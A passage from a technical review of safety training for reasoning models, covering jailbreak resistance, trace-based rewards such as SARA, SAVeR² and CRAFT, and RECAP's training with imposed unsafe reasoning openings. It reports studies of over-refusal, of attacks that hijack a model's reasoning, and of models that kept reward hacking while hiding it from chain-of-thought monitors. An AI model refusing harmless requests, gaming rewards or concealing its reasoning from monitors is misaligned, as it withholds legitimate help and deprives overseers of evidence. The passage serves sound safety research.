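
The unsafe responses that remained also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, both versions were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. It did slightly worse than the refusal-trained version on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

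These tests did not include an attacking program that adapts to the model. Their dual-use results are still relevant to jailbreaks, since many jailbreaks give a harmful request an innocent purpose. A judge that looks at how dangerous the answer is should be less affected by the stated purpose. However, the graders scored one response at a time, so the results do not show whether an attacker could piece together dangerous instructions from several partial answers.

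### What OpenAI discloses about its 2026 models

OpenAI has said less about how it trains its more recent models to resist jailbreaks. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that reasoning helps them follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, credits new training techniques for making the model much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not describe the techniques or the reward.

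OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal helped the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. There is no matching figure for refusals of legitimate security questions, so some of the improvement could come from Astra refusing more security requests of any kind. However, OpenAI reports that on difficult requests in general, Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones.

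OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users whom the company flags as potentially high-risk, and to refuse more of their dual-use requests. Separate classifiers and later checks for abuse add further protection, so a jailbreak that works on the model alone might still fail against the complete product.

The overview also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which is a concern for anyone who relies on reading traces. OpenAI does not attribute this to its safety rewards. If OpenAI's judge still ignores the trace, as it did in 2024 and 2025, that has not been enough to keep Astra's traces as revealing as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

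Yuan and colleagues cite the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic describes a similar preference for responses that follow its policy and are more helpful. They note that this balances safety and helpfulness without explicitly combining separate scores for them.

### Whether explicit rules help

*STAR-1* (2025) applies the supervised half of deliberative alignment to open models, without the reinforcement learning stage. It sets out policies for eight categories of harm, has DeepSeek-R1 reason about harmful requests with the relevant policy in view, and selects about 1,000 examples for fine-tuning.

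Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of training teaches a model to match prompts with rules and refuse as soon as a rule seems to apply. They asked a model trained on STAR-1 data and extra benign examples how to beat one's wife at checkers. The model cited the harassment and discrimination policy in its reasoning trace and refused.

They also question whether a model needs to memorise detailed rules. Adding one sentence to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model, reminding it not to answer requests that violate regulations, raised its share of safe responses by 12 to 15 percentage points. It also raised over-refusal from about 5% or 6% to between 12% and 15%. Longer prompts that listed categories of harm or included specific rules led the models to apply rules that did not fit. They believe the difficulty is in recognising when a rule does not apply.

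ASCL keeps 107 rules in a separate document that the model can look up while it reasons. The model first learns to imitate about 3,500 examples, some with lookups and some without, and then trains by reinforcement learning. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a benign prompt that sounds dangerous, a response earns 0.5 for being safe and 1 for complying. An unsafe answer to such a prompt therefore earns more than a refusal, which strongly discourages over-refusal. Broken formatting or an invented lookup reduces the reward to zero.

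During this training, the model began to look up rules too often. A penalty of just 0.1 per lookup on benign prompts made it stop consulting the rules for them within 50 steps. Wang and colleagues instead multiply each rollout's advantage by a weight

$$w_i \propto \left(\frac{G}{N_i}\right)^{0.5}$$

where *G* is the size of the group and *N*ᵢ is the number of rollouts that made the same choice about looking up rules. If seven of eight rollouts use a lookup, the remaining one counts about 2.6 times as much as each of the others, unless a limit on the weights applies. On Qwen3-4B, the weighting improved reasoning scores by 2.6 percentage points over plain GRPO, but it also raised over-refusal from 4.4% to 6.0%.

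These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests:

| Version | Safe responses | Over-refusal | Over-refusal without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| STAR-1 with extra benign data | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| ASCL, supervised stage only | 97.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
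| ASCL, both stages | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

ASCL appears to refuse fewer benign prompts than the original model, but that result depends on OR-Bench, which also supplied its benign training prompts. On the other four tests, it refused somewhat more than the original model, though still much less than STAR-1. Qwen3Guard, which provided the training reward, also judged the test responses, so the safety scores are probably too favourable.

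The comparison with STAR-1 does not isolate the effect of memorised rules either, because only ASCL had a reinforcement learning stage. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test by rewriting their own examples so that the model appealed to "my safety guidelines" instead of looking anything up, then repeating both training stages. This version had the lowest general reasoning scores of the four they compared. The test is clearer evidence for their claim that memorising rules harms reasoning than for their claim that it causes over-refusal.

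*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) also finds drawbacks to explicit rules. Referring to detailed rules improved harmlessness only inconsistently and made models systematically less helpful. Simple rules combined with example cases worked better, and the paper uses them in CADA, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own safety reasoning.

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He thinks deliberative alignment is a good way to stop a model from making mistakes within a set of written rules, but cannot make up for rules that fail to capture what people want. An attacker who finds a harmful request that the rules allow does not need to trick the model.

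OpenAI uses its written policy to teach the model how to reason and to define what the judge rewards. Wang and colleagues' evidence concerns only the first use, because their reward came from a guard model with its own definition of harm. A written policy could therefore still be useful for judging, even if the model does better without memorising it.

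## Rewards based on the reasoning itself

Rewards based only on the final answer can reinforce a harmful reasoning trace when a refusal follows it. They can also discourage good reasoning. If the model recognises the harm in its trace but gives a harmful answer anyway, the low reward makes both the correct reasoning and the harmful answer less likely. Scoring the trace separately gives the correct reasoning some reward.

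SARA, SAVeR² and CRAFT, three methods from 2026, add a score for the reasoning to the reward. OpenAI keeps the reasoning trace out of its reward to avoid teaching the model to hide bad intentions.

### How SARA measures mismatches

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* introduces SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment) together with the mismatch rate that the method tries to lower. One judge reads the trace sentence by sentence and looks for a safety-aware sentence, which recognises that the request is harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A passing mention of risk does not count. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, assesses the whole trace and, separately, the answer. The mismatch rate is

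$$\mathrm{DSAR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\,[\,r_i \neq s_i\,]$$

where *s* is 1 if the answer is safe, and *r* is 1 if the trace contains a safety-aware sentence or Qwen3Guard finds it safe as a whole.

The "or" makes the measure lenient. A trace that sets out dangerous methods and then decides to refuse counts as safe, although Zhou and colleagues singled out that pattern in DeepSeek-R1 as one of the worst cases. The rate is also zero for a model whose traces and answers are all harmful, so it means little without the share of safe answers.

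The researchers measured five models on StrongREJECT, first with each model's own trace and then with an imposed opening of harmful reasoning from a smaller, weakly safety-trained model:

| Model | Mismatch rate, own trace | Mismatch rate, imposed opening | Safe answers, imposed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 5.8% | 37.4% | 97.4% |
| R1 8B (from Qwen3) | 2.6% | 33.2% | 87.9% |
| R1 8B (from Llama) | 23.6% | 28.8% | 50.2% |
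| R1 14B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 53.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.7% |

Only 2.6% of Gemma's answers were harmful after an imposed opening, so nearly all its mismatches were harmful traces followed by safe answers. The paper reports that imposed openings raised the mismatch rate for every model, but the 14B model's rate fell slightly on this test.

Three people labelled 100 of the 14B model's responses, and the automatic classification matched their majority verdict on 92 of them. The classification had found 13 harmful traces with safe answers and five safe traces with harmful answers.

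The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of harmful and benign prompts. These were much further apart just before an answer than just before a trace, which they attribute to rewards that cover only the answer. However, they took the measurement before the answer by making the model skip its trace, so the model had not reasoned at all. This result may help explain why R1 models answered so safely under ZeroThink. It does not mean that the model lacks the information earlier, since Ri and colleagues could usually predict a refusal from the first token of the trace.

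### SARA's reward

For a harmful prompt, half of the reward depends on the trace and half on the answer:

$$R_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{2}\,c\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,a$$

Here *c* and *a* are the probabilities that IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, assigns to the trace and the answer being safe. *N* is the number of sentences in the trace, and *k* is the number that come before the first safety-aware sentence. If no sentence is safety-aware, *k* equals *N* and the trace gets no reward.

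For a benign prompt, the reward ignores the trace:

$$R_{\text{benign}} = 1 - \frac{q}{10}$$

where *q* is a refusal score from 0 to 10, which a 32B R1 model assigns to the answer.

These invented scores for a trace of 20 sentences show how the bonus for early recognition works:

| Trace | *c* | *k* | *a* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, recognises the harm at once | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
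| Harmless, recognises the harm halfway through | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Harmless, never calls the request harmful | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dangerous, recognises the harm near the end | 0.2 | 18 | 1 | 0.51 |

A trace that turns to something harmless without an explicit warning therefore gets no more reward than a dangerous one, even though it is safe by the mismatch measure. The bonus also depends on the trace's length. If the warning comes in the third sentence, the bonus factor is 0.5 for a trace of four sentences and 0.95 for one of 40, so the model can gain reward by adding harmless text after the warning.

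SARA trains on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign prompts that tend to provoke refusals. Half of the examples start with an imposed opening, a technique from RECAP, which rewards only the final answer. The researchers trained RECAP on the same prompts, so the comparison mainly isolates the reward. These are the results for the 8B R1 model built from Qwen3:

| Measure | Original | RECAP | SARA |
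|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware traces, imposed opening | 53.4% | 57.8% | 75.1% |
| Safe answers, imposed opening | 87.9% | 99.4% | 97.4% |
| Mismatch rate, imposed opening | 33.2% | 29.1% | 14.7% |
| Safety-aware traces, own trace | 56.6% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe answers, own trace | 79.8% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| OR-Bench benign prompts answered | 67.6% | 67.0% | 91.2% |

The imposed openings come from StrongREJECT prompts, and the other safety results come from the SafeChain dataset. SARA's advantage over RECAP in the trace appears almost entirely after an imposed opening, and its answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's in both settings. On the 14B model, SARA's share of safety-aware traces after an imposed opening was only six points higher than RECAP's. Both methods remained weak against H-CoT, an attack on the reasoning process, and about half of their answers were safe.

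The same judge, which detects safety-aware sentences, supplied both the training reward and the test score. With two judges not used in training, SARA scored 15 and 18 points higher than RECAP after an imposed opening, close to the 17-point lead with the original judge, so the model did not just learn to score well with one judge.

Rewarding a model for recognising harm early in its trace is evidently a less reliable way to make its answers safe than rewarding the safety of the whole trace. In an experiment that varied the reward, a model rewarded only for the safety of the whole trace gave safe answers 99.4% of the time after an imposed opening, the same rate as with a reward for the answer. A model rewarded only for early recognition of harm wrote a safety-aware sentence in more of its traces (71.6%) but gave fewer safe answers (93.3%). When it generated its own traces, 87.4% of its answers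 were safe, compared with 98.8% for RECAP.

### SAVeR² and agreement between trace and answer

*SAVeR²* divides the reward for a harmful prompt into four scores, each from 0 to 1:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{harmless}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}$$

GPT-4o assigns all four scores. A different model first writes guidelines for each prompt, listing the risks the trace should identify and the harmful content a response might contain. These guidelines reduced GPT-4o's average error relative to human scores from 0.16 to 0.10.

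- The reasoning score gives half a point for identifying every key risk and half for keeping usable harmful detail out of the trace.
- The harmlessness score penalises harmful content. The paper describes it as covering the trace and the answer, though the instructions it prints for GPT-4o mention only the answer.
- The consistency score gives up to 0.4 if the answer follows logically from the trace, 0.3 if it adds no new information, and 0.3 if it carries out the trace's decision.
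- The usefulness score rewards constructive advice alongside a refusal.

If the trace ends in a refusal but the answer gives instructions, the consistency score is close to zero. This score would not detect self-jailbreak, where the harmful answer is quite consistent with the trace, so the reasoning and harmlessness scores have to penalise those responses.

On benign prompts, SAVeR² rewards the model for reasoning that the request is safe, for answering consistently with that conclusion and for being helpful. Unlike SARA, it therefore scores the trace on both kinds of prompt.

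Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on responses to 100 prompts. They then discarded the prompts the model already handled well and favoured those of moderate difficulty. This selection should also reduce the number of uniform groups, which give GRPO no signal.

The researchers tested the traces with Beyond Safe Answers, a set of prompts designed to check whether a model's reasoning shows awareness of risk. For the 14B R1 model, the results were as follows:

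| Training | Traces that passed | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 85.1% |
| PPO with one safety score | 12.3% | 98.3% |
| GRPO with one safety score | 40.9% | 99.9% |
| STAR-1 | 57.0% | 97.3% |
| SAVeR² | 76.3% | 99.8% |

This is some of the clearest evidence for scoring the trace. Ordinary reinforcement learning made nearly every answer safe, but GRPO barely changed the traces and PPO made them considerably worse. The benefit of scoring them seems to depend on model size. In the 1.5B model, 30.6% of traces passed after SAVeR² and 29.3% after STAR-1, while the pass rate for the 671B DeepSeek-R1 rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

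Rewarding agreement between the trace and the answer contributed much of the gain. On the 7B model, removing this consistency score lowered a combined measure of safe traces and answers from 78.0 to 47.9. Removing the harmlessness score instead lowered it to 46.1, and removing the reasoning score lowered it to 52.1.

The method also made the 7B model refuse more harmless prompts. Its over-refusal rate, averaged over three tests, rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and without benign training prompts it reached 47.7%. The paper presents 22.3% as a good result, but it is good only in comparison with STAR-1's 35.0%, not with the original model's 4.7%.

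SAVeR² also tries to protect reasoning ability while it trains for safety. Each update combines a safety gradient *g*ₛ and a reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ, which describe the parameter changes that would improve each goal. If the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The term ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative when a step towards safety would harm reasoning, and in that case the correction makes it zero. The researchers prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected step does not harm reasoning, and they bound any remaining harm by the squares of the step sizes. They describe this as effectively eliminating the loss of reasoning ability. The 7B model's average over five general tests fell by less than a point, but its score on the coding test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8%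 to 33.7%.

### CRAFT and the model's internal states

A judge can read only the text of a trace. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, which also scores the model's hidden representation at the last token of the trace.

The first stage converts that representation into a vector *z* and trains the conversion so that safe traces, unsafe traces and "rethink" traces, which are not clearly harmful but need another look, fall into separate regions. A small classifier then uses *z* to estimate the probability *p*_z that the trace is safe.

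The second stage applies GRPO with a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$R_{\text{latent}} = \alpha\cos(z,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta\cos(z,\mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma\cos(z,\mu_{\text{rethink}})$$

$$R_{\text{text}} = 2p_y - 1 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - |\,p_z - p_y\,|$$

Each *μ* is the centre of a region, and the cosine is highest when *z* points towards it. An external evaluator supplies *p*_y, the probability that the final response is safe. If the hidden state looks unsafe, with *p*_z at 0.2, but the response is a refusal with *p*_y at 0.95, the consistency reward is 0.25. A response that is harmful throughout can earn the full consistency reward, so CRAFT relies on the other two rewards to discourage it.

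Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the 8B R1 model built from Llama, using GPT-4o to judge the text of the traces. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged over StrongREJECT prompts with and without attacks, the harm score fell from 0.610 to 0.112 for traces and from 0.429 to 0.063 for answers. Across both models and two sets of prompts, harm scores fell by an average of 82.1% for traces and 89.6% for answers. The main results do not include an over-refusal rate, so some of this improvement may come from extra caution.

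Removing the consistency reward undid about 64% of the average gain on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, compared with about 60% for the latent reward and 42% for the text reward. The rewards for hidden states therefore improved the written traces and answers too.

The paper also includes a proof that its rewards rule out superficial safety, meaning a safe response that follows unsafe internal reasoning. If GRPO reaches a local optimum, the average gap between *p*_z and *p*_y must be small:

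$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,|\,p_z - p_y\,|\,\big] \le C\epsilon$$

where *C* is a constant and *ε* is the size of a small change to the hidden representation. The proof assumes that the policy can make this change while its output stays the same. If a gap remained, such a change would reduce it and raise the reward, so the policy would not yet be at an optimum.

This assumption limits what the proof establishes. If the hidden state can move without changing the output, the policy can also satisfy the consistency reward by moving *z* to where the classifier scores it as safe, while the trace stays as harmful as before. The proof guarantees only that two scores agree, so the trace's safety depends on how well *p*_z keeps tracking it during training. The drop in the text's harmfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, is better evidence for CRAFT.

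*SafeGRPO* (2025) applies trace rewards to models that read images as well as text. A harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together, so the model has to assess the picture, the text and the combination. Each of the roughly 3,000 training examples has safety labels for all three, and fixed rules check the model's stated assessments against them, so no other language model has to judge the reasoning. However, a correct label in the trace does not prove that the model used it.

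### Whether the model learns to hide its reasoning

A model rewarded for its reasoning trace can improve its score by reasoning differently or by leaving incriminating reasoning out of the trace. A judge that reads only the trace can't distinguish the two.

In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the traces of stronger reasoning models during coding tasks and look for reward hacking, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. Reading the traces could work far better than watching only the models' actions and outputs. OpenAI then added the monitor to the training reward. Light optimization produced more capable and better-behaved models, but under stronger optimization the models kept hacking and stopped revealing their intention in their traces.

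Google later produced a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings:

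- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

Signs of hacking rose by 26% even as the terminology fell by 61%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its hacks, and most of the drop in terminology came from it writing less about them. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

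The size of the effect may differ between models. Cheng observes that Gemini models control what they write in their traces better than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this. More control over its trace should make it easier for a model to satisfy a trace judge without changing its behaviour.

The SARA paper cites OpenAI's study but does not test for hidden reasoning. Its additional judges and human labellers read the same text as the original judge, so they could detect a model that exploited one judge's quirks but not one that wrote convincing reasoning and then ignored it.

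SAVeR² has the same limitation. Human and GPT-4o scores agreed at least 90% of the time on each of four aspects of a response, which supports the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores. Training also changed the model's token probabilities throughout its responses to harmful prompts, not just in the first few tokens. This shows that training changed the text of the reasoning extensively, but not that the answer depends on the reasoning.

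CRAFT comes closer to rewarding the reasoning itself, because hidden states can contain information that the trace leaves out. But when a hidden-state classifier is part of the reward, reinforcement learning also favours changes to whatever features the classifier relies on. A new classifier, trained after reinforcement learning and never used as a reward, would be a better check.

Ri and colleagues sampled many answers from different points in a trace. Repeating this experiment on models trained with SARA or SAVeR² would test more directly whether the models' safety-aware sentences influence their decisions or come after the models have already decided.

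### From shortcuts to refusals

The findings about shortcuts probably apply only partly to harmful requests, because the incentives differ. In a coding task, a successful hack still earns the reward for passing the tests, so a model that hides the hack from its reasoning keeps that reward and avoids the penalty. SARA, SAVeR² and CRAFT also penalise the harmful answer, so a model gains nothing by concealing a plan to comply, as long as the answer judge is accurate.

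SARA's results fit this. After an imposed opening, 14.7% of the 8B model's responses had a mismatch between trace and answer, but only 2.6% of its answers were harmful. At least 12.1% of the responses must have combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, so safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer made up at most a small part of the mismatches.

A model again has an incentive to hide harmful reasoning when the answer judge makes mistakes. Jailbreaks often disguise a request so that a harmful answer looks harmless, and a model could earn full reward by pairing that answer with reasoning that also looks harmless. A consistency score would then reward the agreement between them.

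Traces also matter for different reasons in the two settings. A monitor can use a trace that mentions a shortcut as evidence, so removing the mention only destroys information. But a trace that explains how to make a weapon is dangerous in itself if users can read it, so removing the instructions is worthwhile even if the model was always going to refuse. Trace rewards are therefore most attractive for open models. A company that hides its traces from users and monitors them internally gains less from these rewards and risks losing evidence its monitors need.

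Training on harmful requests could still affect reasoning traces on other tasks. A model that learns to keep suspicious-looking text out of its reasoning might also stop mentioning shortcuts it takes in code. The SARA and SAVeR² experiments measure general abilities but not whether this happens. A developer could check by giving the model coding tasks with tempting shortcuts before and after safety training, and comparing how many shortcuts it takes with how many it mentions in its reasoning.

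## Training models to recover from unsafe reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning never has a model continue from reasoning that someone else wrote, so one defence is to start some training rollouts from bad reasoning. The model gets a high reward only if its answer is still good. RECAP takes the bad reasoning from other models, while a later method, Self-ReSET, takes it from the model's own mistakes.

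### How far an imposed opening moves a model

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how strongly models follow reasoning they did not write. For each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, they placed the first 200 words of one model's reasoning at the start of another model's trace. The openings came from the least safe of five R1 models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and from the safest, which has 32 billion. GPT-4o judged the final answers. These are the shares it rated safe:

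| Model | No imposed opening | Opening from R1 1.5B | Opening from R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | 14.01% | 13.31% | 51.12% |
| R1 7B | 35.94% | 20.77% | 63.58% |
| R1 8B | 57.83% | 45.05% | 71.24% |
| R1 14B | 67.75% | 47.59% | 69.33% |
| R1 32B | 72.20% | 35.14% | 74.44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21% | 76.68% | 84.35% |

Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe openings lowered the R1 models' scores by 36.4% and the safer ones raised them by 91.7%. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is so large mainly because the 1.5B model's score more than tripled from a very low base. The effects are about equal in percentage points, with a drop of 21 and a rise of 20.

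Inserting text had little effect by itself. When the 1.5B and 32B models continued from their own openings, their scores changed by only 0.7 and 2.2 points. Larger models were not always more robust, since the 32B model lost the most points and ended up less safe than the 8B and 14B models given the same openings. Qwen3-4B lost 11 points even when it continued from the 32B model's openings, probably because its own reasoning would have been safer.

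Openings also changed other kinds of behaviour. Qwen3-4B answered 84.0% of XSTest's benign prompts on its own and 93.2% when given openings from the 32B model. On a set of mathematics problems, the 32B model's openings raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.2%, though such openings may already contain part of the solution.

Ri and colleagues found that a model's decision to refuse or comply is often predictable before it writes any reasoning. Imposing an opening on the model's reasoning can still reverse this early leaning.

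### How RECAP works

RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) first appeared in October 2025, and Peng and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026. Before training, they give half of the safety-related prompts an opening of up to 500 words that points in the wrong direction:

- For harmful prompts, the 7B R1 model, which has little safety training, writes several traces. A guard model helps to select an unsafe one.
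- For benign prompts, the openings argue for refusal. They come from the same 7B model after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, which made it refuse too readily.

During training, the model continues the trace from this opening and writes an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the opening argues against explaining how to kill a Python process. A model trained in the ordinary way went on to refuse, while the RECAP model changed course and explained how to stop the process.

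The reward depends only on the answer. IBM's Granite Guardian scores the safety of answers to harmful prompts, and a Llama model gives answers to benign prompts 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for an unclear response and 1 for compliance. A model that follows the opening therefore earns little reward on either kind of prompt.

Since every opening is wrong, the model could also learn to contradict whatever comes at the start of its trace. The unaltered prompts should discourage this shortcut, because on those prompts the model would be contradicting its own sound reasoning.

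RECAP adapts DAPO's objective to cover only the tokens that the model wrote:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i (n_i - k)}\sum_i\sum_{t=k+1}^{n_i}\ell_{i,t}\right]$$

Here *k* is the number of tokens in the opening (zero for an unaltered prompt), *n*ᵢ is the length of rollout *i* including the opening, and *ℓ* is a single token's term in the GRPO objective. Because the sum starts at *k* + 1, a safe answer does not directly reinforce the unsafe opening before it. Leaving out the opening's tokens may make little difference, since all rollouts in a group share them and the rollouts' advantages add up to zero, so most of the effect on those tokens would cancel.

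Unsafe openings may also reduce the problem of uniform groups. If a model refuses a direct request in all 16 rollouts, an unsafe opening can make some of them fail, so the rewards differ within the group and provide a training signal.

### What RECAP achieved

The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 benign ones that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems without imposed openings. Peng and colleagues trained the 8B R1 model built from Llama and the 14B R1 model. For comparison, they ran ordinary DAPO on the same prompts without any openings. The table gives the shares of safe answers to harmful prompts, of benign prompts answered and of mathematics problems solved:

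| Test | 8B before | 8B DAPO | 8B RECAP | 14B before | 14B DAPO | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 57.83% | 96.81% | 99.68% | 68.69% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe opening, safe | 45.05% | 79.23% | 98.70% | 49.20% | 80.51% | 98.08% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 24.40% | 72.90% | 88.75% | 34.40% | 77.60% | 91.65% |
| FORTRESS, safe | 60.83% | 68.86% | 86.84% | 57.91% | 67.85% | 80.17% |
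| XSTest, answered | 90.40% | 78.00% | 91.87% | 96.00% | 96.80% | 96.80% |
| FORTRESS benign, answered | 90.00% | 82.80% | 91.80% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 97.60% |
| MATH500, solved | 81.00% | 82.20% | 83.60% | 86.40% | 88.80% | 90.00% |
| AIME 2024, solved | 70.00% | 66.67% | 70.00% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 86.67% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced almost two thirds of the 8B model's improvement under unsafe openings, although its training included no such openings. RECAP removed nearly all of the remaining failures.

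The test openings came from the 1.5B R1 model and the training openings from its 7B relative, so the two sets may have been similar in style. This is less of a concern given a further experiment, in which Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with openings from a small Llama model. On the same test, 99.68% of Qwen3-4B's answers were safe, compared with 80.21% after DAPO.

The gains on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS are more surprising, because the attacker in those tests writes only the prompt. Peng and colleagues also tried attacks that disguise requests as code, reword them or search for text that changes the model's output. Across five such tests on the 8B model, 52% to 71% of answers were safe after DAPO and 79% to 88% after RECAP. RECAP helps against jailbreaks the model was not trained on, but the model still gave harmful answers to 12% to 21% of these prompts.

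The results do not seem to depend on the choice of judge. Three people labelled 250 responses and rated 82.0% of DAPO's and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe. Three automated judges gave figures within about one percentage point of these.

The improvement in over-refusal is less certain. On the 8B model, DAPO reduced the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered to 78%, while RECAP avoided this drop. But when Peng and colleagues left the mathematics problems out of the training set, DAPO's figure was 90.4%, so most of RECAP's advantage depends on the training mixture. The differences in mathematics scores are small, and one AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points. Peng and colleagues conclude that RECAP preserves mathematical ability and in some cases slightly improves it, but the evidence for improvement is weaker.

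### Which openings teach the model something

To find out how many prompts to alter, Peng and colleagues trained the 8B model on the 2,000 safety-related prompts, with unsafe openings on different shares of the harmful ones:

| Harmful prompts with an opening | Safe with unsafe opening | WildJailbreak, safe | FORTRESS, safe | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54% | 69.15% | 71.32% | 90.40% |
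| A quarter | 95.21% | 67.15% | 71.92% | 96.00% |
| Half | 96.46% | 79.25% | 80.40% | 92.00% |
| Three quarters | 96.81% | 85.79% | 85.18% | 91.16% |
| All | 97.44% | 80.40% | 82.66% | 89.80% |

Peng and colleagues chose to alter half of the prompts as the best compromise. Altering all of them left the model at least as safe but made it refuse more benign prompts. Altering three quarters worked best against jailbreaks. They suggest that a model that always starts from reasoning supplied to it does not learn to begin its own reasoning safely.

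Lengthening the openings from 100 to 500 words raised the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words that share fell to 80.6%, although results on FORTRESS improved further. The clearer drawback was reduced helpfulness, as the share of XSTest prompts answered dropped from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The content of the opening mattered most. The model gave safe answers on WildJailbreak 89.5% of the time after training with unsafe openings, 63.4% after training with no openings, and only 33.9% after training with safe ones. Rollouts that follow a safe opening are nearly all safe and earn similar rewards, so the model learns little about what to do without an opening.

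Small differences between these versions are weak evidence, because the 8B model trained without openings scored 69.2% on WildJailbreak in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

### When the attacker controls more of the trace

Peng and colleagues then gave the attacker more control. In one test, unsafe reasoning replaced the entire trace, so the model could write only the answer. In another, the attacker interfered again after the model had continued, for up to three rounds. These are the shares of safe answers on StrongREJECT:

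| Test | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace replaced, 8B | 70.29% | 98.08% |
| Whole trace replaced, 14B | 73.48% | 96.49% |
| One round of interference | 79.23% | 98.72% |
| Two rounds | 70.29% | 98.08% |
| Three rounds | 69.65% | 97.44% |

Peng and colleagues describe RECAP's effect as more frequent self-reflection. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the RECAP model's traces included self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. After an unsafe opening, the first reflection usually came well into the trace, so the model was not just reacting to the point where the imposed text stopped. But in the first test, where someone else had written the whole trace, the model could not reflect, and its answers were still safe about as often. RECAP must therefore also have taught the model to give a safe answer regardless of the trace.

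Results in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* support the same conclusion. After RECAP was retrained for the paper, nearly all answers to imposed openings were safe, although in many of the reasoning traces the model did not recognise the harm.

The same paper's results also cast doubt on how much the openings add. The 8B R1 model built from Qwen3, when trained with RECAP's reward but no openings, gave safe answers 99.8% of the time when later tested with an opening, slightly more often than after training with openings. Openings did help the 14B model, which gave safe answers 99.0% of the time after training with them and 92.7% after training without them. The 8B model was already much safer before training (87.9%, compared with 53.7%), so the reward alone may have been enough for it.

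The openings in these experiments were much shorter than RECAP's originals, at about 100 tokens after a fixed phrase, and were probably easier to overcome. Peng and colleagues found a large benefit for Qwen3-4B, which was also fairly safe before training. Training with openings seems most useful when the model starts out weak or the imposed reasoning is long.

### Bad reasoning earlier in the conversation

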